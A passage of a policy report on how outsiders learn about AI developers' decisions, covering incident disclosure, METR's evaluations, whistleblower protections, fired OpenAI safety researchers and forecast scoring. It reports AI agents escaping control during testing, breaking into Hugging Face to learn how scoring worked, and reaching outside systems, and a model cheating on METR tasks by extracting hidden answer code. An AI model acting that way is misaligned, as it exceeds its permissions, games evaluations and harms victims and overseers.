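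Laypeople also can't tell whether a training run is dangerous, and three weekends on a panel won't change that. This is a good reason to leave such judgments to people like METR's evaluators, but a weaker reason to exclude laypeople from decisions about priorities, where the disagreement is largely about what people want. The plaintiffs in Idaho showed that the state had treated them unfairly even though they could not inspect the formula that set their budgets. Some questions require knowledge of both the risks and what people want. A citizens' panel deciding how fast to automate AI research would need to know something about the risks, so it would depend on whoever briefed it.

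Participation can also be a form of publicity. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein warned that the powerful can use it to claim that they considered every side while changing nothing. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of outside experts that made the company look more careful for about four years. Most of the board's members resigned in 2022 because Axon had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan, and Axon paused it. Critics whom a company invites in can influence it by resigning and embarrassing it, though they can do this only once.

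The hardest objection is that there is no agreement on who counts as the public for a global technology. About 1,000 Americans helped write rules for a model that people use all over the world, and Meta consulted people in four countries. A larger sample would be fairer, but Cohen and Suzor point out that the affected public for a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it. A global lottery is possible. In 2021 organizers chose 100 people from around the world for an assembly on climate change, which met online and presented its conclusions at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, though no government had to respond.

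For some decisions, the affected group is reasonably clear. Residents can object to a data center, screenwriters to a studio's use of AI, and patients to a hospital's. The decision to automate AI research affects nearly everyone a little, and the effect on any one person is not yet easy to prove, so no group is the obvious one to have a right to object. A country could still give that right to its own citizens, as it does with other decisions that have effects abroad. Americans would then have a say over OpenAI that people in Chile or Nigeria would not. That is hard to justify in principle, but at present none of them have a say.

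## How much outsiders can find out

A citizens' panel, an embedded evaluator and an attorney general all need evidence about what a developer is doing before they can usefully object to it. Competition depends on such evidence too, since customers can't leave a company over a problem they haven't heard about. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and outsiders get it by several routes that differ mainly in who controls them.

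| Route | Who decides what outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company | Readers can't tell what it left out |
| Incident reports required by law | Legislators define an incident, and the company judges whether an event qualifies | Reports may go to officials and stay there |
| Subpoenas and lawsuits | Officials and judges | Slow, and usually tied to a suspected violation |
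| Independent research | The researcher, within the access the company allows | Rarely reaches unreleased models or internal use |
| Insiders who speak | The employee | It can cost the employee a job |

The Hugging Face break-in shows that what outsiders can find out depends heavily on how they get their information. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and its investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found two flaws in the company's software that had let the agents in. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it.

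The victim of an intrusion can't see the intruder's reasons. State attorneys general, drawing on Hugging Face's interim report, wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 4, 2026) that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, the METR and Redwood investigators, who had read the agents' messages inside OpenAI, concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked.

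### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to the complaint that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the same filing, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that outside researchers had also found fewer incidents on their own than OpenAI admitted to.

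It isn't clear that both numbers count the same thing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define "loss of control". Its examples include agents getting into foreign government health databases and gaining administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and that the filing also describes agents reaching the internet during tests and misusing shared software services.

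Other definitions give very different totals. In the nonprofits' lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs describe loss-of-control events as ones in which models "acted without human intervention", which taken literally includes the routine activity of any agent. They refer to reports of thousands of such events and autonomous attacks across several companies, and their examples include an agent that got around a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. The narrower definition in California's SB 53 requires a death or injury, so OpenAI's total under it might be zero.

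OpenAI may have an innocent explanation. It could have grouped several escapes into one public incident, or left out cases that never affected anyone else's computers, but it hasn't said so in the replies that news outlets quote. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NBC Los Angeles that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had notified the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Both statements can be true even if more than 50 incidents remain unpublished. OpenAI also has reasons to say little while it is being sued, and no court has tested the state's figures.

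The number came out because an official with subpoena power asked for it, but even that official got little beyond the total. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The details matter more than the count because a count doesn't show how long a run continued after OpenAI detected a problem. On September 20, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

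Laws that require incident reporting do not necessarily make the details public. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The office is to publish anonymized, combined information once a year from 2027, so readers may learn that incidents happened but not at which company.

### What METR could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol

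Evaluators see more than the public does, but their contracts can limit what they disclose. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed OpenAI's approval. According to a METR footnote, both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

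That right covered a good deal, because METR's measurement had partly failed. METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. The margin of error on the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

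METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The report's most important conclusion therefore depended partly on information from the company, and OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion if the scores weren't public.

There is no sign that OpenAI abused this power, but the report's conclusion was reassuring, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have handled an alarming one. If OpenAI had blocked part of the report, METR might not have been free to explain why, and the public could have taken the lack of a warning to mean that METR had found no problem. The November contract with Apollo is better in this respect, since it bars OpenAI from withholding information merely because it is unfavorable. Even so, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats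 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, mentions METR's statement that OpenAI had redacted some findings from its pilot with embedded researchers.

### Checking and scoring what companies publish

Published documents can be useful even when the company chose every word. In early 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, compared OpenAI's safety framework with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged that the company had broken California's AI safety law. The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

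The Midas Project could bring its allegation only because OpenAI had published a rule. But whether OpenAI had broken it depended on how well the model worked alone, and for that OpenAI cited indirect tests and its own judgment. Company claims about safeguards have the same weakness. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. But OpenAI already knew what the monitors were supposed to find, and an outsider would also want to know how many harmless runs they flag.

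The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of two indexes that try to compare companies systematically. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts gave eight companies letter grades based on 35 indicators, covering subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and a questionnaire that companies could decline to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. The institute campaigns for a slowdown in AI development, so a skeptic may distrust its choice of questions, though the outside experts set the grades.

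The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how many of 100 facts a company discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change in the set of companies and from harder questions, so it doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models on users.

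Neither index can establish that a published statement is true. A company would earn credit for a well-written incident policy whether it had disclosed 27 of its 80 incidents or all of them. A company can also raise its score by publishing more documents without changing how it works, while a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The indexes are best at showing what a company has declined to publish when its competitors have published it, so journalists and legislators can ask the company why.

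### Whistleblower law in California, the EU and Congress

Employees can fill some of these gaps because they know what the published reports omit. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention those warnings when it answered a congressman's questions on August 31, according to a later letter from House Democrats that Constantin describes.

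SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

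An engineer outside the safety teams must rely mostly on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it doesn't help much when the worrying conduct is legal.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent. But member states apply the directive through their own laws, so an employee in San Francisco would probably get little protection from it.

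Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure breaks no law. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November 2026.

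The American measures protect reports to officials and managers. An employee who takes the same concern to METR has no clear protection under SB 53 or the federal bills, although METR may be better able to understand it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had helped promote the staff letter calling for slower development.

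The dispute began with a leak to The Information, which reported on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated. According to Hindustan Times, its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the break-in. A week later OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information.

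The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety or for working with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done or put anything in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid models whose reasoning humans can't read, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

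OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the three described in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that they had used Signal for a purpose it was not approved for, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

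A company may reasonably investigate who leaked the design of its newest model, and disappearing messages to an outside researcher would make any investigator suspicious. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of the three mishandled. Its position on Wang is particularly hard to follow, because the spokeswoman also said the company had no problem with the email access itself. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commenters believed the researchers, but few of them could have seen the evidence either.

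Whoever is right, other employees may decide to keep quiet. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The three write in their letter, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, that such abrupt dismissals are "chilling the open culture" of the company. OpenAI could reduce the damage fairly easily by adopting Korbak's suggestion of clear rules on how staff may deal with outside assessors, so that employees know in advance which conversations could get them fired.

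Twenty House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions on October 29, including what the three had shared and why that justified firing them. They also asked for a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. A letter can't compel an answer, but Democrats take control of Congress in January, and their committees will then be able to issue subpoenas.

### Protecting researchers who test products

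Researchers who have never worked for a developer face a different risk. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime requires asking it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also worry about lawsuits under American computer crime law or the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks.

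In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to let someone independent decide who counts as a researcher. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

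These would be voluntary promises, and a company could word them to exclude research it disliked. A statute would be firmer, but American law has moved slowly. The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that doesn't prevent private lawsuits. In 2024 the Library of Congress rejected an exemption from copyright law for research into AI trustworthiness. It reasoned partly that the researchers' main problem was the platforms' control over accounts, which a copyright exemption wouldn't fix.

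Legal protection would help most with products the public already uses, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It wouldn't have helped researchers find the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because no one with an ordinary account could have tested the unreleased model involved.

### The case for secrecy, and ways to limit it

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A precise account of how an agent escaped could show attackers how to repeat it, especially if the affected organizations haven't yet fixed their systems. A full report of the information a model can provide about pathogens could help someone make a pathogen. Details of a model's design would let competitors benefit from the research without paying for it. METR itself considers it reasonable for a developer to check reports for such information.

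A trade secret can also be the safety issue. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff employee-like access but excluded "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, because of the high risk of leaks. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about architecture because a new design could let a model reason at length without writing its steps down. An evaluator may not need to see the design to check this. It would often be enough to test whether people can still follow the model's reasoning, and to publish the result without describing the architecture.

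American freedom-of-information law offers a model for handling redactions. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), courts have generally expected a government agency that withholds documents to list them and explain which legal exemption covers each one. If the requester objects, a judge can read the documents in private and decide whether the agency may withhold them. The Illinois audit law requires stated reasons for redactions but doesn't provide a neutral reviewer.

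A neutral reviewer for AI would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a real danger and should have no financial tie to the developer. A judge with an independent technical adviser might fill this role. The reviewer should work to a deadline, or a company could keep a finding secret by disputing it until the model was obsolete. Security researchers already use a similar deadline, commonly giving a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. This gives the company time to protect its users but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret forever.

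For the most sensitive material, a few vetted people could read everything and publish only their conclusions. The public would have to trust these readers, so the company must not be able to choose them on its own or block conclusions it dislikes. The terms of METR's June contract did not meet the second condition, even if OpenAI behaved well.

OpenAI could answer most of outsiders' questions about its 80 incidents by listing the date of each, whether the agent left the company's systems, whether it affected anyone else, and how long detection and shutdown took. The company could withhold victims' names and technical methods and explain why. The list would be of little use to an attacker, and it would show whether the 27 public cases were the serious ones.

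### Strategy, budgets and research agendas

All these routes mainly give outsiders evidence about safety. A developer's safety plan under SB 53 has to cover catastrophic risks, and a subpoena usually has to relate to a possible violation. Suppose an OpenAI employee knew that the company had moved most of its computing power from medical research to automating its own work, and thought the public should know. If the change was lawful and posed no specific danger, SB 53 would not protect the employee even for telling the attorney general.

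Some information about priorities does get out. OpenAI chose to publish how it redistributed computing power after restricting Astra in August. Companies that sell shares to the public must report what they spend on research, but generally as a total, not broken down by goal. Musk's lawsuit made public emails from OpenAI's early years in which its founders argued over money and control, but most of them were at least six years old by then. Someone who wants to contest the 2028 target needs to know this year how much of OpenAI's computing power serves it, what the company gave up to pursue it, and what its staff said against it, but no law described here requires OpenAI to tell them.

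## Whether outsiders can test the companies' forecasts

OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 combines a prediction that AI will be able to do this research by then, a plan to build the system itself, and a judgment that the world will be better off if it succeeds. Even if OpenAI revealed how much of its computing power serves this goal, critics would still have to decide which of the three they were disputing.

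### Prediction, plan and judgment

An outsider can test a company's prediction by waiting to see what happens. Waiting is a poor test of a plan, because the company can spend more on it, quietly lower the standard for success or drop it. Someone who objects to a plan needs to know what it costs, what else the money could build and who has the power to change it. Whether the result is desirable depends partly on values, so people have to contest that judgment with reasons and, in the end, through politics or bargaining.

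Winning one of these three arguments doesn't settle the other two, though it is easy to think it does. A forecaster who shows that an automated researcher won't work before 2032 has given no reason against building one, and persuading everyone that it would be a disaster doesn't show that OpenAI will fail.

Companies often mix forecasts with statements of intent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that if current trends hold, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. This is partly a statement of intent, since Anthropic's own spending affects whether the trends hold.

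### How to score a prediction

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a rule for scoring weather forecasts. A forecaster states a probability between 0 and 1. Afterward the event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

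Suppose a company gives an 80% chance that an AI system will complete a particular research project without help by the end of 2027, while an outside panel gives 30%. If no system does, the company scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the panel scores 0.3² = 0.09, which is much better because lower scores mean smaller errors. If a system does, the company scores 0.04 and the panel scores 0.49.

Under the scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. A company that says 80% to impress investors while privately believing 50% will score worse over many forecasts than if it had said 50%.

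The better forecast won't necessarily score better on any one question. With these two forecasts, the company would have the better expected score if the true chance were above 55%. If it were 60%, the company's forecast would be the better one but would still have a 40% chance of scoring worse. Outsiders therefore need dozens of results before they can say much about who forecasts well.

Each question also needs an exact event, a deadline, a probability and a judge who doesn't work for the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard for companies' answers about who controls AI. They would count an answer only if it included a date and a number that someone else can measure.

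### Forecasts that nobody can mark wrong

Few company forecasts meet these conditions. In a 2026 post about its research institute, Anthropic predicted that "far more dramatic progress" would follow within two years. This forecast has a deadline but no specific event, so almost any new model could fulfill it. Forecasts about AGI are also hard to test when a company keeps changing its definition of the term. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. That looks like an overpromise, but he had named no test that could show whether it came true.

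People can dispute whether a forecast came true even when it gives a precise number. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this had already come true inside Anthropic, though his original remark hadn't seemed to be only about the company. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. By that measure, the company had apparently still not reached 90% eight months after the deadline.

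Amodei may have been counting something else in October, such as code that engineers later threw away. He hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it, so he could claim success even though his critics said he had missed. Still, Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and anyone who expected it to stay there was further off than he was.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

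A company can also define a milestone, measure it and announce the result, as OpenAI did with its research intern. Anthropic has tried to be more systematic. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its research and development AI performs, and figures on how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to give the public better information while the world considers slowing down.

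The index borrows a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. Epoch listed more than sixty tasks that researchers at a frontier developer do, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic rated its own work in a similar way and concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of it, meaning that Claude does that work under human supervision. The figure was below 1% in February. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work.

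Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat them because the records of who did what are inside the company. The rater may also overestimate or underestimate how much a similar model contributed. If Anthropic replaces the rater with a newer model, some of the next change in the index might come from the new rater rather than from changes in the work.

Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and have third parties validate it. That would make companies easier to compare, but OpenAI's data can't show whether Anthropic's 26% is right. Outside evaluators could check that figure by drawing a random sample of the rated work, having people rate it without seeing the model's ratings, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings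 agreed. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor its figures, so such a check may become possible.

METR has already shown how useful such a check can be. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a survey of its staff to argue that catastrophic risk from its current models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With only that evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research.

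METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked a possibility: AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Six months later METR reported that this was happening. Anthropic had let METR's researchers interview staff and see internal data over 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026.

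Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of the gain either didn't carry through from individual researchers to the finished model or went into less important work. They may also have overestimated it. Either way, a company that published only the staff's figure would have given a very misleading picture of its pace.

The 1.9 figure is better evidence, but METR relied on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch developed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Anyone can apply it to released models, but only Anthropic and those it gives access can test the unreleased ones, which account for much of the recent acceleration.

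Anthropic also redacted a lot of material, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a respectable reason, but the redacted material included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasters need that analysis to judge whether the trend will continue.

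### Independent forecasts in 2026

Several groups outside the companies publish forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and this report uses its figures from July. On the company side, The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic's Jack Clark had estimated probabilities of AI building its own successor.

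| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | An AI successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
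| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

The companies' forecasts appear to be about twenty years earlier than the experts', but much of the gap comes from different definitions of the system being forecast. OpenAI's system would have to do one job, while the institute's would have to do nearly every desk job better than most people who do it for a living. The stricter Metaculus question also requires a system that could assemble a model car.

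Only Clark attached probabilities to dates in a way that allows Brier scoring, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). He gave a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with "no human involvement" by the end of 2028. If none has done so by then, his forecast scores 0.36. Someone would first have to decide whether "no human involvement" allows a person to approve the budget.

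METR and Epoch mostly supply trends, which other people turn into forecasts. METR uses hired programmers' recorded times to estimate the length of task a model can manage, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in April 2026 that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic gives a similar figure.

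METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Nobody will be able to score Anthropic's forecast about tasks that take weeks unless someone builds much longer tests in time.

These groups aren't fully independent of the industry either. Google DeepMind paid for the work on Epoch's index, though the code is public and anyone can check it for mistakes. METR takes no money for its assessments, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company could withdraw either kind of support without breaking any rule.

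### Too slow and too fast

Outsiders have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025. The two groups' forecasts therefore earned Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The institute has since acknowledged that recent results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

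People much closer to the labs made a similar mistake. According to thezvi, METR's team didn't expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only if you include unreleased models. Outsiders were wrong partly because they lacked evidence the companies had, so their poor record is a better argument for giving them more data than for leaving forecasts to the companies.

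Independent forecasters sometimes err in the other direction. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By November 2026 thezvi thought the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

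Kokotajlo's group published its own grades, which frontier developers don't usually do for their executives' forecasts. They could fix this cheaply. Each developer could answer the same 30 or 40 questions as an outside panel every quarter, with an independent body writing the questions and deciding what happened. Companies would learn whether their private information helps them forecast, and the rest of us would learn how much weight to give them. [The questions would have to leave out events that a company can bring about by itself, such as the release date of its next model.]

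### Refusing the companies' question

Better scoring would still leave people arguing about when AGI will arrive, which some critics think is the wrong question. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products built with them, and both from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because people have to learn new habits, organizations have to change how they work, and laws have to adapt. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In dangerous settings such as hospitals, demands for safety slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust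 benchmarks as a guide to usefulness, since a lawyer's work is different from answering bar exam questions.

"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. Like the companies' forecasts, this rival one mixes claims about what will happen with claims about what should, and outsiders should test it just as hard. Its prediction that AI's transformative effects will take "decades" isn't much easier to score than the companies' prediction of "far more dramatic progress".

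In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the goal. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. They also describe a "goal lottery", in which researchers may adopt a goal because money and circumstances favor it, and they argue that a promise of general ability lets researchers postpone deciding what a system is for. They want researchers to pursue multiple, more specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them. Their objection challenges the companies' plan and judgment, and it would stand even if every forecast were correct.

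Defenders of the companies reply that skeptics have a bad record. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years. One example, CORE-Bench, is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because they helped create it. It tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later.

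That is strong evidence against the view that the methods would stall, but weaker evidence against the argument that adoption will be slow. Anthropic's staff felt 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled, which is roughly the gap Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But a doubling within a year isn't slow. An AI company is its own customer and can adopt a new model as soon as it works. The usual obstacles to adoption are weakest there, and METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks. AI research could therefore accelerate while hospitals and courts change slowly, which would make both sides partly right.

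Experts outside the companies disagree about where AI-assisted research will lead. At a 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some participants took seriously the possibility of a dramatic acceleration with extreme risks, while others saw such research as a mundane extension of existing software, according to the center's *When AI Builds AI*.

Fast progress is an even weaker reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, because reaching a goal quickly doesn't show that it was the right goal. But it does weaken one part of their case. If general models keep beating specialized ones at specialized jobs, someone who wants better tools for medicine may have good reason to support general research. Nobody can settle that without comparing what the alternatives would achieve with similar resources.

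### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had a public body that made such comparisons. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it was tired of depending on the executive branch and industry for technical advice. The OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and a separate council of outside experts advised them.

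Most studies began with a request from a congressional committee, and the board had to approve it. Staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, such as companies, unions and consumer groups. Panel members commented on the work but didn't have to endorse the result, so no single group could block a conclusion. After outside review, OTA published a report that set out several policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. It produced about 750 studies.

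The law required OTA to identify alternative technologies and programs and to compare their effects. If a committee had asked, OTA could therefore have examined whether a country should automate AI research or spend the money on something else. Its board could also issue subpoenas, which today's forecasters cannot do.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) challenged a projected future at least once. In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information, examined the idea for OTA and concluded in 1984 that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. The Defense Department wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had other experts review it and stood by it. Research on missile defense continued, but Congress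 and the public had an assessment from someone who wasn't running the program.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress, which had promised to cut its own spending, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports often arrived after the vote. A Republican congressman, Amo Houghton, led an attempt to save it, so the divide wasn't purely partisan. OTA cost only about $20 million a year, but few voters knew it existed, and the legislators it advised could close it by not funding it.

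The complaint that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked too slowly would be more serious for AI. A full assessment often took a year and a half or more, and a study of AI research begun in early 2025 would have missed most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A revived office would need to publish short updates between its larger studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019, but Congress hasn't restored OTA.

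### The international scientific panels

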